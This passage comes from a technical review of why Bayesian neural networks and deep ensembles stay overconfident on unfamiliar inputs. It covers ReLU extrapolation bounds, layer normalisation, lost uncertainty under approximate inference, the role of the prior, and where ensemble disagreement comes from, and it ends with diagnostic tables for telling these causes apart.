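Kristiadi and colleagues derive a bound that applies in every direction. For a last-layer Gaussian, the limiting confidence is at most

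σ( ‖μ‖ / √((π/8)λ_min) )

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean weight vector and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the posterior variance in the narrowest direction. The proof covers two classes and relies on the approximation behind the moderation formula. A second theorem applies to a Gaussian over all layers, but it also replaces the network with a linear approximation in its weights.

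The bound is always below 1, so a Gaussian rules out complete certainty in the limit, but the bound can be so close to 1 that the difference doesn't matter in practice. For example, if μ = (2, 0) and the two weights are independent with variances of 16 and 0.01, the bound is σ(31.9), which is practically 1, although the actual limit is 0.69 when only the first feature grows. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge in their follow-up paper that the bound can be loose and that a BNN can remain overconfident. In an extreme example, their last-layer model was 99.9% confident on scaled noise in the ten-class MNIST test.

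Widening the prior lowers the limiting confidence. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, for a Laplace approximation around fixed trained weights, confidence falls at every input as the prior variance rises. With one weight, the posterior variance is σ₀² / (1 + σ₀²h), where σ₀² is the prior variance and h measures how sharply the training data constrain the weight. The posterior variance therefore stays below 1/h however wide the prior is. If h = 1 and the mean slope is 2, the posterior standard deviation stays below 1, and the formula's limiting confidence stays above 0.96. A wider prior also reduces confidence on familiar inputs, so making the prior as wide as possible is not a solution.

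If the variance instead grows cubically, it outgrows the square of the mean. The numerator of z is then proportional to δ and the denominator to δ^1.5, so z shrinks like 1/√δ and the confidence slowly tends to one half. δ must grow 100-fold for z to fall tenfold.

A finite network can't produce this growth, because beyond its last bend its output is a straight line with uncertain slope and height, and the variance of such a line grows at most quadratically. If the function could bend at every position c from 0 outwards, with an independent random change of slope at each, the combined variance at x would be proportional to ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = x³/3. Kristiadi and colleagues base their infinite-feature method on this idea and prove that, under similar approximations, its confidence approaches 1/K for K classes as the input moves further away.

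### The limit for an ensemble is a vote share

The analysis of an ensemble needs no Gaussian assumption. Each member is a ReLU network with its own regions, and each eventually votes for one class by giving it a probability of almost 1. The averaged probability of a class therefore tends to the share of members that vote for it, and the ensemble's confidence tends to the largest share. With five members, the limiting confidence is 1 if all vote for the same class and 0.6 if they split three to two.

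Each member's entropy also tends to zero, so expected entropy does too, and mutual information approaches predictive entropy.

| Votes of five members | Limiting confidence | Predictive entropy and mutual information (nats) | Class variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for one class | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 1 for each of five classes | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.8 |

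The vote-share result applies to any fixed collection of ReLU networks, including samples from dropout or HMC. With a full posterior, the limiting confidence is the posterior probability that a network predicts the most popular class, as it was for the single Gaussian weight.

The number of members also sets a lower limit on confidence. Five networks can predict at most five different classes, so on a ten-class problem their limiting confidence cannot fall below 0.2, twice the ideal of 0.1. With ten networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it cannot fall below 0.1, which is 100 times the ideal of 0.001.

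The variance of the logit f keeps growing with δ when ensemble members have different slopes, even if their averaged confidence tends to 1. For five members that agree on the class and have slopes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the variance is 2δ², or 20,000 at δ = 100.

### Scores that level off need not show confidence

Ulmer and Cinà prove a related theorem for any finite number of ReLU classifiers when a single feature grows and the others stay fixed. If each network's matrix V has no zero entries in the last region, maximum probability, class variance, predictive entropy and mutual information all converge to fixed values.

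The assumption means that every logit responds to every feature. In Ulmer and Cinà's opening two-dimensional example, about 6.3% of the plotted points had a matrix with at least one zero, and these points were all in the same corner of the map. Ulmer and Cinà explain that the assumption fails when a decision boundary runs parallel to the axis of the scaled feature.

The theorem shows that the scores level off, but not necessarily at high confidence. For example, the matrix of a classifier with logits x + y and x − y has no zero entries, but x cancels out of the gap between the logits. The first class therefore has probability σ(2y) for every x. If y = 0.1, the confidence is 0.55 no matter how large x becomes. An ensemble that splits three votes to two also levels off, at 0.6.

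For a single network, Ulmer and Cinà reach the stronger conclusion that confidence tends to 1, under the extra assumption that no two logits respond equally strongly to the scaled feature. If every ensemble member meets this assumption, the vote-share result also holds for a single feature.

The example with x + y and x − y also shows a gap in the proof. The proof relies on the gradient of the prediction vanishing with respect to all features, but here the prediction still changes with y, however large x is. The conclusion about fixed values still holds, because the softmax of logits that change linearly always converges, even when V contains zeros.

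Ulmer and Cinà also describe entropy backwards, as greatest when one class has all the probability, so the formula is more reliable than their description for interpreting a map with the theorem.

They conclude that models meeting their conditions cannot reliably detect OOD inputs. This is a stronger claim than the theorem supports, because a score that levels off well above the scores of familiar inputs would still detect distant inputs. How often this happens depends on how the votes divide, which the theorem does not determine.

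### Other activations and normalisation

Many newer networks, including most transformers, use smooth activations instead of ReLU. A common one is GELU, which computes tΦ(t), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. GELU is close to t for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their theorem extends to it.

Rocha and colleagues provide some evidence that GELU networks also extrapolate in straight lines. They trained a GELU network with 64 hidden units to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. A single GELU flattens out on one side, but 34 of the units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, so each side had units that kept growing. The network's slope settled at 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. Of 15 trained networks of different sizes, 14 had outputs that grew without limit in both directions,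 and the exception had only positive input weights.

These were regression networks with a single input, so they didn't test a classifier's confidence. But the algebra suggests the same outcome for a GELU classifier without normalisation. Once every unit is far from zero, the logits are almost straight lines, and the class whose logit rises fastest dominates the prediction.

Sigmoid networks level off instead, because each unit has a maximum and a minimum output. In the same experiment, the sigmoid network levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, while the true value at the edge of the training data was 9. If a classifier's f levelled off at 20, its confidence would still be 0.999999998, so an upper limit on the logits does not guarantee useful uncertainty.

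Layer normalisation also stops the linear growth. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. When the input is very large, both the values and their standard deviation are proportional to δ, so δ cancels out. Later layers then receive almost the same numbers at δ = 2,000 as at δ = 1,000, and the logits become constant along the line. Batch normalisation with stored training averages does not have this effect, because it divides by a number that does not depend on the input.

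Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that a single layer norm anywhere in an infinitely wide network trained to convergence with squared error keeps the expected output within a fixed limit for every possible input. Without a layer norm, the expected output has no limit for some training sets. The expected output is an average over random starting weights, so the theorem doesn't put the same limit on each individual network.

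This guarantee depends on the training process. Ziomek and colleagues also show that a network with layer norms can minimise the training loss and still have outputs of any size. This is a reason for caution with BNNs, because a posterior can include weight settings that ordinary training would rarely reach.

In practice, layer norm improved predictions on unfamiliar proteins. Ziomek and colleagues trained small networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones. Networks with a layer norm explained 50% of the variance in the target, compared with 31% for those without. The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the networks were uncertain about the larger proteins. A classifier whose logit gap stayed at 10 would still have a confidence of 0.99995.

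### Do real inputs ever get far enough?

The ReLU theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a pixel has a maximum value. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images. One could therefore object that it explains little beyond overconfidence on unrealistically large inputs.

To measure how much scaling was necessary, Hein and colleagues increased δ on images of uniform noise until an ordinary network reached 99.9% confidence. They then set every out-of-range pixel to the nearest valid value and counted how many of the images still received more than 95% confidence.

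| Training data | Median δ for 99.9% confidence | Images above 95% confidence after returning to the valid range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

These factors are far below the 2,000 used in some of the scaled-input tests, and the networks remained overconfident on nearly all the images when pixel values were kept within the normal range. But these images are unusual because so many of their pixel values are at the maximum. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and then capping it sets about 88% of the values to that maximum, so a typical CIFAR-10 example is almost white. The same networks were less confident on unscaled smoothed noise, with mean confidences of 46% on MNIST and 61% to 83% on the other datasets.

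Training can also push the overconfident region much farther away. After Hein and colleagues trained an MNIST network to be unsure about noise, the median factor rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵. The theorem still applied, but it mattered only at distances far beyond any real input.

The strongest evidence for the objection comes from ordinary images and text. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with shifts such as corrupted photographs and sketches of familiar objects. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a small model to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the networks' predictions generally came to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the share of each class in the training data, or 10%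 each for ten equally common classes.

Kang and colleagues trace this behaviour to the later layers. Unfamiliar inputs produced features that matched the main directions of the weight matrices less well, so the signal shrank as it passed through the network. The constant bias terms then dominated the output and happened to produce a prediction close to the class shares. The shrinking signal is consistent with the small feature vectors that Pearce and colleagues found for unfamiliar images.

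Their result does not contradict the theorem, because scaling an image differs from replacing it with an unfamiliar one of similar brightness. Suppose a ReLU network without biases produces logits of 0.6, 0.3 and 0 for an unfamiliar image. Its confidence is only 0.44. Multiplying the image by 20 raises the logits to 12, 6 and 0, and the confidence to 0.9975. Confidence is low for the original image because its logits are close together, but enough scaling widens even a small gap between them until confidence is high.

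Kang and colleagues' evidence also has limits. They studied single networks on inputs that still belonged to the training classes, and they found exceptions such as adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network. Even if predictions move towards the class shares on average over a dataset, some images can still receive high confidence.

The objection is therefore convincing for most ordinary photographs, and straight-line extrapolation should not be the default explanation when a classifier fails to recognise that a photograph is unfamiliar. The objection is much weaker for tables of measurements and other inputs without a natural maximum.

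### The sign to look for

Straight-line extrapolation produces a plateau in a plot of averaged confidence against distance. For a single ReLU network, the plateau is at 1. For a BNN or an ensemble, it can be anywhere from 1/K to 1, and the curve may approach it from below, as in the one-weight example. A plateau is consistent with this cause, and its height shows whether the model is overconfident.

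A plateau alone is not conclusive, because layer norm and sigmoid units can also produce one. To distinguish these cases, the tester should plot the gap between each network's top two logits along the same line and check whether the gap grows by the same amount over equal steps.

| Gap between the logits in each network | Averaged confidence far away | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grows in a straight line | Near 1 | Straight-line extrapolation, with nearly all networks voting for the same class |
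| Grows in a straight line | Levels off between 1/K and 1 | Straight-line extrapolation, partly offset by networks voting for different classes |
| Levels off | Levels off at any height | Normalisation or a saturating activation |
| Keeps bending | Still changing | The inputs have not reached the last region of every network |

For an ensemble, the plateau in confidence should also match the largest share of votes, which can be checked without extra computation. If a five-member ensemble levels off at 0.6, three members should be voting for the same class. A mismatch means that at least one member is still close to its own decision boundary, or that its logits have stopped growing.

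The same plot can show whether the objection about bounded inputs applies to a particular model. The theorem is relevant to that model in use if the logits already grow in straight lines within the range of real inputs. If they do so only at 50 times the maximum pixel value, the tester should look for another explanation of any overconfidence on real images.

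## Second cause to check: the approximation or the prior

A BNN can be confident on unfamiliar inputs because its approximate posterior has lost uncertainty that the exact posterior has, or because the prior makes the exact posterior confident there too. A more accurate inference algorithm can fix only the first problem. There is good evidence for both causes. Mean-field and dropout approximations can lose uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data, and exact inference under common priors does not guarantee uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

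### Lost uncertainty between clusters of data

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict a number instead of a class. Uncertainty here is the variance of the output f across plausible weight settings. The training data were two groups of noisy points from a sine wave, with a gap between them. Under HMC, the plausible functions nearly coincided at the data and spread out in the gap. Under mean-field variational inference, the same network gave about the same spread in both places, so the difference came from the approximation.

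They also devised a test for real tabular data. They sorted the examples by each feature in turn, trained on the lowest and highest thirds, and tested on the middle third. On two datasets, the mean-field network did about as badly as a point-estimate network. The point-estimate network's log-likelihood was dozens or hundreds of nats below that of a linearised Laplace approximation, which keeps the correlations between weights and treats the network as linear in its weights near their trained values. With the usual random split, the mean-field network was among the best methods, so a standard test would have missed the problem.

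Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs have this problem because the approximations treat weights as independent. Let hᵢ(x) be the output of hidden unit i, wᵢ its output weight and b the output bias. If the first layer is fixed and the output weights are independent, then

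Var f(x) = Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) hᵢ(x)² + Var(b)

Each hᵢ(x)² is zero up to some point and then rises like a parabola, so the sum is convex. The variance anywhere between two points therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those points. This result covers Monte Carlo dropout, provided dropout is not applied to the inputs.

Under a mean-field Gaussian, the first-layer weights vary too, and the limit is slightly looser. For example, if two points lie on opposite sides of the origin, the variance at any point on the line between them that is closer to the origin than either is at most the sum of their variances. If the variance is 0.01 at both data clusters, it can be at most 0.02 at such a point, whatever the prior or the optimiser.

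A made-up network with three hidden units shows why correlations matter. The units compute max(0, x + 1), max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), and their output weights are s, −2s and s, where s is random with mean 0 and variance 1. The output is s times a tent shape that peaks at x = 0 and falls to zero at −1 and 1.

| Output weights | Variance at x = −1 | At x = 0 | At x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated, as above | 0 | 1 | 0 |
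| Independent, with the same individual variances | 0 | 1 | 8 |

When weights are correlated, changes in some can cancel the effect of changes in others at the data points, while the function still varies in the gap between data points. An approximation with independent weights cannot do this, so to fit data at x = 1 it has to reduce the weights' variances, which also removes the uncertainty at x = 0.

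### Deeper networks have the same problem in practice

With two hidden layers, the limit no longer holds. Foong and colleagues proved that sufficiently wide networks of this depth can match any continuous mean and variance over a bounded region, even with a mean-field or dropout approximation. But training doesn't necessarily find these solutions.

The approximations were compared with a matching GP. As the layers of a BNN become wider and the prior variance of each weight shrinks in proportion, the prior distribution over functions approaches a GP. The network's depth and activation function determine the GP's kernel. Exact inference in GP regression requires only matrix algebra, so the GP serves as a reference for the exact posterior. For networks with one or two hidden layers, HMC agreed closely with the GP posterior.

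Foong and colleagues computed an overconfidence ratio, the GP's standard deviation divided by the approximation's, at 300 points along a line through two clusters. Between the clusters, both approximations were often overconfident by a factor of about ten, and at the clusters they were somewhat underconfident. Adding layers did not help. In another experiment, the researchers started training from a solution that was suitably uncertain in the gap, and further training removed that uncertainty. The training objective therefore seems to be partly at fault.

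The lost uncertainty also caused practical problems. On a dataset of 11,934 ship-engine measurements with 14 features, each model started with 5 labelled examples and chose 50 more, always taking the one with the highest variance. The table compares the resulting test errors with those from randomly chosen examples. A model that always predicts the average has an error of about 1.

| Model | One hidden layer: chosen | One hidden layer: random | Four hidden layers: chosen | Four hidden layers: random |
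|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching GP | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field BNN | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The mean-field BNN with one hidden layer was so confident about the clusters nearest the origin, which lie roughly between the others, that it never chose an example from them. As a result, its choices were far worse than random ones.

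These results are only a limited explanation of overconfidence in classifiers. If two clusters belong to different classes, the decision boundary passes between them, and averaged confidence is low there even without much variance. The missing variance matters more when both clusters belong to the same class. The theorems also put no upper limit on variance outside the clusters, so they cannot explain why a model is confident far to one side of them.

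### Why exact inference is no guarantee

D'Angelo and Henning ask whether even the exact posterior would detect unfamiliar inputs. Their thought experiment has only two hypotheses, functions g and h that differ at every input. The data come from g and cover a limited range. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on g, so functions sampled from it agree everywhere, including at inputs far outside that range.

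Suppose that g is 0 everywhere, h is 1 everywhere, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Each observation adds 2 nats on average to the log-odds in favour of g. After ten observations, the log-odds are about 20, and h has a probability of about two in a billion. The inference is correct, but the model has almost no uncertainty left for detecting an unfamiliar input.

The example shows that Bayes' rule alone does not produce disagreement away from the data. The prior must also give functions that fit the data equally well but differ elsewhere enough probability to affect the predictions. The example does not show that BNNs fail, because a neural network can represent far more than two functions.

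### How the kernel shapes uncertainty

In GP regression, it is possible to see exactly where this disagreement comes from. With kernel k and training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the posterior variance at x is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ)

The term k(x, x) is the prior variance. The sum is the variance the data remove, and the weights βᵢ(x) depend on the training inputs and the noise.

For the RBF kernel in the first section's example (length scale 1, prior variance 1), one training point at 0 and a noise variance of 0.01 give

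σ²(x) = 1 − exp(−x²) / 1.01

This is about 0.01 at x = 0, 0.64 at x = 1 and 1.00 at x = 3. D'Angelo and Henning compare the sum to kernel density estimation, which estimates a distribution by placing a small bump on every data point. The variance is then roughly a constant minus the density of the training data, as OOD detection requires.

The comparison fails for a ReLU network's kernel because the prior variance varies with the input and the kernel does not measure distance. For a network with one input, one infinitely wide hidden layer and both prior variance parameters set to 1, the prior variance is 1.5 + x²/2. The table shows the results for a single training point at x = 10 with the same noise as before.

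| Test input | Distance from the training point | RBF posterior variance | ReLU prior variance | ReLU posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 51.5 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 20 | 1.00 | 451.5 | 5.9 |
| −10 | 20 | 1.00 | 51.5 | 51.5 |

The inputs 30 and −10 are equally far from the training point, but the ReLU variance is almost nine times as high at −10. Functions from this prior tend to continue in nearly straight lines away from the origin, so an observation at 10 constrains them strongly at 30 and hardly at all at −10. The ReLU kernel still gives every distant input in the table more variance than the training point, so its variance is informative, but it does not follow the density of the data.

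### Small experiments with exact inference and HMC

D'Angelo and Henning mapped these variances for 20 training points from two Gaussian clusters in a plane. Uncertainty was low only around the clusters with the RBF kernel, but its pattern did not follow the data with the ReLU kernel. They also ran HMC on finite networks, including one with layers only five units wide, and the maps resembled those of the matching GPs, so the infinite width is unlikely to have caused the result.

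On a harder dataset, with training points on two concentric rings, ReLU networks were not clearly uncertain at the centre or between the rings, where there was no data. A ReLU prior can leave uncertainty in one gap and not in another, so this result can be consistent with the matching GP of Foong and colleagues, which was much more uncertain between two clusters than at them. A tester therefore can't assume that exact inference will be uncertain in every gap.

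Most of these experiments treat two-class classification as regression on the labels −1 and 1. The formula for the posterior variance contains the training inputs but not their labels, so swapping labels between points would leave the variance map unchanged, and the map cannot show uncertainty that follows a decision boundary. The map shows where the plausible functions disagree, while a classifier's averaged confidence also depends on the magnitude of their mean.

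D'Angelo and Henning's appendix reports a more direct test, which uses HMC to sample classifiers for the two clusters. The ReLU classifiers disagreed little in some regions without data, in both their logits and their predicted probabilities. Networks with cosine or RBF units did better. However, the ReLU network had 5 hidden units, the cosine network 100 and the RBF network 500, so the networks differed in size as well as activation. The comparison also covers only one small dataset.

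### A piece of clothing and a difficult digit

For images, D'Angelo and Henning used SplitMNIST, which divides the ten digits into five pairs. They trained each model on 1,000 images to distinguish the two digits in a pair, using exact regression with the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network. They then selected the test digit with the highest variance and the Fashion-MNIST image with the lowest. The model was less uncertain about the clothing than about the digit.

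This comparison pairs the most difficult digit with the clothing image hardest to detect, so it is weak evidence about typical images. The appendix gives AUROCs as percentages for the full test sets.

| Kernel | Digits outside the pair | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 84.9 | 89.3 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 88.4 | 99.0 |
| One-layer ReLU | 88.4 | 99.5 |

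The ReLU kernel was the best of these four at detecting clothing, even though its variance does not track density in the plane. D'Angelo and Henning explain why the RBF kernel loses its advantage on images. Some clothing images are closer to the training digits, pixel by pixel, than some test digits are, so no length scale separates the two. With a short length scale, some test digits fall outside the low-variance region around the training images, and with a long one, some clothing images fall inside it.

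In an earlier workshop paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) acknowledge that they could only run experiments on low-dimensional problems because of the computation required. They also argue that the limits of BNNs at detection must be fundamental, because BNNs are often only slightly better at it than models without epistemic uncertainty. That argument is weak on its own, since nearly all BNNs in such comparisons use rough approximations. A more convincing test would run something close to exact inference on an image network.

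### HMC on an image classifier

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran three HMC chains on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 and collected 720 samples. The run took as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. The table gives AUROCs, in per cent, for HMC's averaged confidence, an ensemble of 50 networks, Mahalanobis distance, and ODIN, a detector that adjusts a network's softmax score.

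| Method | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 → SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 85.7 | 88.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| ODIN | 85.8 | 96.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.2 | 99.1 |

HMC beat the ensemble by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.9 points on SVHN. Even with better inference, HMC was still 11 points behind the Mahalanobis detector on SVHN, whose house numbers look nothing like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. For this network and prior, the approximation is therefore probably not the main reason that averaged confidence misses unfamiliar images. The results don't include the margins of the missed images, so we can't tell whether those images were far from the decision boundary.

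There is also some doubt about how close HMC came to the exact posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compared separate chains using the R̂ statistic, which is near 1 when the chains vary over the same range. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images, but it was very large for some individual weights. The chains agreed well on most predictions without having explored all the same weights.

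### Why Bayesian averaging can do badly under shift

HMC did worse on corrupted images, where the classes stay the same. The table shows percentage accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on the corrupted set, CIFAR-10-C. The last column shows how often each method predicted the same class as HMC on the corrupted images. For HMC itself, this column compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement with HMC, corrupted |
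|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 | 86.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| Mean-field BNN | 86.5 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| Single network | 83.4 | 71.0 | 72.0 |

HMC was the most accurate method on ordinary images and the least accurate on corrupted ones. The mean-field BNN agreed with HMC less often than the ensemble did, but it was more accurate than HMC on corrupted images. Good results under shift are therefore no evidence that an approximation is close to the exact posterior.

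A follow-up paper, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traces the problem to directions in which the training inputs never vary. The simplest case is a corner pixel that is black in every MNIST image:

1. The pixel's value is always 0, so its first-layer weights have no effect on the training predictions.
2. The data therefore contain no information about these weights, and under an independent prior their posterior is the same as their prior.
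3. If noise raises the pixel to 0.8 at test time, each hidden unit receives 0.8 times a random weight. With a prior standard deviation of 1, this adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.8.

The same happens with any exact linear relationship between inputs, such as two features that always add up to 1. If an input breaks the relationship, the prediction depends on weights that the data never constrained.

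A point-estimate network trained with a penalty on large weights avoids this, because the penalty pushes the unused weights to zero. The network then ignores the corner pixel, and so does an ensemble of such networks. Without the penalty, the unused weights stay at their random starting values.

This robustness could be a disadvantage for detecting unfamiliar inputs. If every member of an ensemble ignores the corner pixel, changing it cannot make them disagree. Under HMC, the random weights that reduce accuracy should also increase disagreement, which would help flag the input as unfamiliar. Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy on these inputs but not detection, so this remains a prediction. Their results are still a good reason to report accuracy under shift and OOD detection separately.

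### Is a better prior the answer?

A defender of BNNs could reply that these failures come from bad priors, not from Bayesian inference itself, and that researchers should choose a prior that expresses uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning partly agree, since they trace the problem to the prior over functions, which the architecture and the weight prior determine together. In one of their experiments, the same network fitted the data well under two different weight priors, but its uncertainty away from the data differed greatly between them.

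A prior that improves predictions can make a model worse at recognising unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning show this with 35 noisy points from a sine wave. An RBF kernel produced high uncertainty outside the range of the data. A kernel that allows only periodic functions let the model continue the wave with confidence, so its uncertainty no longer showed where the data ended. Yet the periodic prior had a lower test error (0.014 against 0.029) and a higher marginal likelihood, a common criterion for choosing between priors.

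The periodic model's confidence is justified because its assumption about the wave is true. This makes it the better model for prediction, but useless for flagging inputs outside the training range. Choosing a prior by test accuracy or marginal likelihood can therefore make detection worse.

The prior that Izmailov and colleagues propose for corrupted images involves a similar choice. It gives the first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs don't vary. This improved accuracy under many corruptions, but it should also reduce disagreement when an input moves in those directions.

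There is also a practical obstacle. Several methods can make a network's prior imitate a chosen GP, but only over inputs that the modeller specifies in advance. Nobody can list every kind of unfamiliar input. D'Angelo and Henning compare having to specify these inputs to training on OOD examples.

Izmailov and colleagues found that accuracy and likelihood on familiar data hardly changed over a wide range of prior variances, and concluded that architecture matters more than the weight prior. They suggest that a wide prior makes nearly every sampled network very confident, but that the networks' average prediction can still be reasonable if they favour different classes. These results are not evidence that the weight prior is unimportant on unfamiliar inputs, because the experiments did not test different priors on such inputs.

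A suitable prior can solve the problem, at least in two dimensions, as the reply claims. But even by the reply's account, the uncertainty comes from the modeller's choice of prior, not from Bayesian inference itself.

### A dispute over what disagreement measures

Epistemic uncertainty is usually measured by mutual information and described as the uncertainty that more training data would reduce. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the measure and the description can conflict. In its main example, every training input is x = 0, and its label is a fair coin flip. A hidden bit J, also equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines the label at x = 1. Mutual information at x = 1 stays at log 2, the maximum for two classes, however many examples are added at x = 0, but a single label from x = 1 reduces it to zero.

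On an input unlike the training data, the correct uncertainty may stay constant or rise as the training set grows. A tester should therefore not judge an uncertainty score by whether it shrinks with more data.

Young also argues that an ensemble's disagreement reflects how it was trained more than what is unknown. In a noisier version of the example, the true mutual information was 0.368 nats. The estimate from eight networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because they all learned to predict 0.5 and so agreed without being overconfident. This is another reason to report predictive entropy alongside mutual information.

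That experiment assumes that training leads every network to the same best prediction, which is not how most deep ensembles work. Young's other case, which is closer to them, uses linear models with more weights than training examples and starting weights with standard deviation α. If the true weights come from a prior with standard deviation τ, the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the exact posterior variance. Doubling the scale of the starting weights therefore quadruples the ensemble's variance without any new information, and the two variances match when α happens to equal τ. For deep networks, the formula is only suggestive.

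### Comparing the model with a reference

To separate the approximation from the prior, a tester can repeat the problem at a size where near-exact inference is affordable:

1. Reduce the data to a few features and a few hundred examples. Keep the activation function, the depth and the prior, including how the prior variance changes with layer width.
2. Check that the approximate model still shows the failure on this smaller problem.
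3. Run several HMC chains with different starting weights. Compute R̂ for the predictions, since chains can differ in their weights and still represent the same functions.
4. For regression with wide layers, compute the matching GP as well. For classification, HMC is the simpler reference, because the GP has no exact formula there.
5. Compare the standard deviation of f and the averaged confidence at the data, in the gaps, and far out on each side of the boundary.

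Both models need the same prior, or the comparison will mix the two causes. The prior's scale can also be unreasonable without anyone noticing. Foong and colleagues point out that in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, a prior variance of 1 on every weight produces functions with a standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin.

| HMC or matching GP | Approximate model | Likely explanation |
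|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Confident | The approximation has lost uncertainty, and better inference should help |
| Confident | Confident | The prior or architecture is the cause, and better inference will not help |
| Confident | Uncertain | The approximation adds uncertainty that the posterior does not have |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | The small problem does not reproduce the failure |

If both are confident, the tester can fit a GP with an RBF kernel to the same small dataset. If the GP is uncertain where the network is confident, the network's prior is the likely cause.

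A large difference in variance may hardly affect confidence. Suppose the reference has a standard deviation of 5 and the approximation has 0.5, so the overconfidence ratio is 10. By the moderation formula, a mean logit gap of 4 gives confidences of 0.77 and 0.98, so correcting the approximation would help a great deal. With a mean gap of 40, which can occur when a ReLU network extrapolates linearly, both confidences are above 0.9999. Better inference would then restore the missing variance but barely reduce the confidence of the averaged prediction.

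## Third cause to check: ensemble members that agree with one another

A deep ensemble has no explicit prior or posterior. Its uncertainty depends on how much its members disagree, and ordinary training does nothing to make them disagree on unfamiliar inputs. If all members extrapolate the same way, their average is about as confident as any one of them. Several studies find members disagree less as networks get larger, but less disagreement does not always mean more confidence.

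### Where disagreement comes from

The members of a standard ensemble differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they are trained on the examples. Each member minimises its own loss, which doesn't include the other members' predictions or any input outside the training set. Their disagreement away from the training data is therefore a by-product of this randomness.

Different starting weights alone can produce most of the disagreement between ensemble members, and so can different data orders alone. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that small language models that differed in both disagreed only about 4% more than models that differed only in starting weights. By their fitted formula, models that share their starting weights and the first 0.5% of training, then see the remaining data in different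 orders, disagree about 92% as much as models trained entirely separately.

The made-up one-input model f(x) = wx + b shows how a random start still affects a model after training. Its only training point is x = 1, with a target of 1. Gradient descent changes w and b by equal amounts until the line passes through that point.

| Starting weights | Trained line | Prediction at x = 1 | Prediction at x = 3 |
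|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2, b = 0 | 1.5x − 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| w = 0, b = 2 | −0.5x + 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| w = 0, b = 0 | 0.5x + 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

If the starting weights are independent with a variance of 1, the variance of the trained predictions is (x − 1)²/2. It is zero at the training point and grows with distance from it, as OOD detection requires. But if every member started with w = b = 0, they would all learn the same line, and the variance would be zero everywhere.

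### Splitting the variance into sources

*Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) carries out a similar analysis for neural networks. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output at another. It is the dot product of the gradients at the two inputs, where each gradient lists how the output at that input responds to a small change in each weight. In the example above, the gradient at x is (x, 1), so the kernel is xx′ + 1. A training step on x′ = 1 therefore changes the output at x = 3 twice as much as the output at x = 1.

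Very wide networks trained with small steps behave almost like models that are linear in their weights. After training with squared error, the prediction is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Q(x) (Y − f₀(X))

where f₀ is the untrained network, X and Y are the training inputs and targets, and Q(x) is a set of weights computed from the kernel. Q(x) determines how corrections at the training points carry over to x.

Members can differ in f₀, which Kobayashi and colleagues call functional noise. They can also differ in Q(x) (kernel noise), because the kernel of a finite network depends on its starting weights. In the straight-line example, Q(x) = (x + 1)/2 for every member, so all the disagreement is functional noise.

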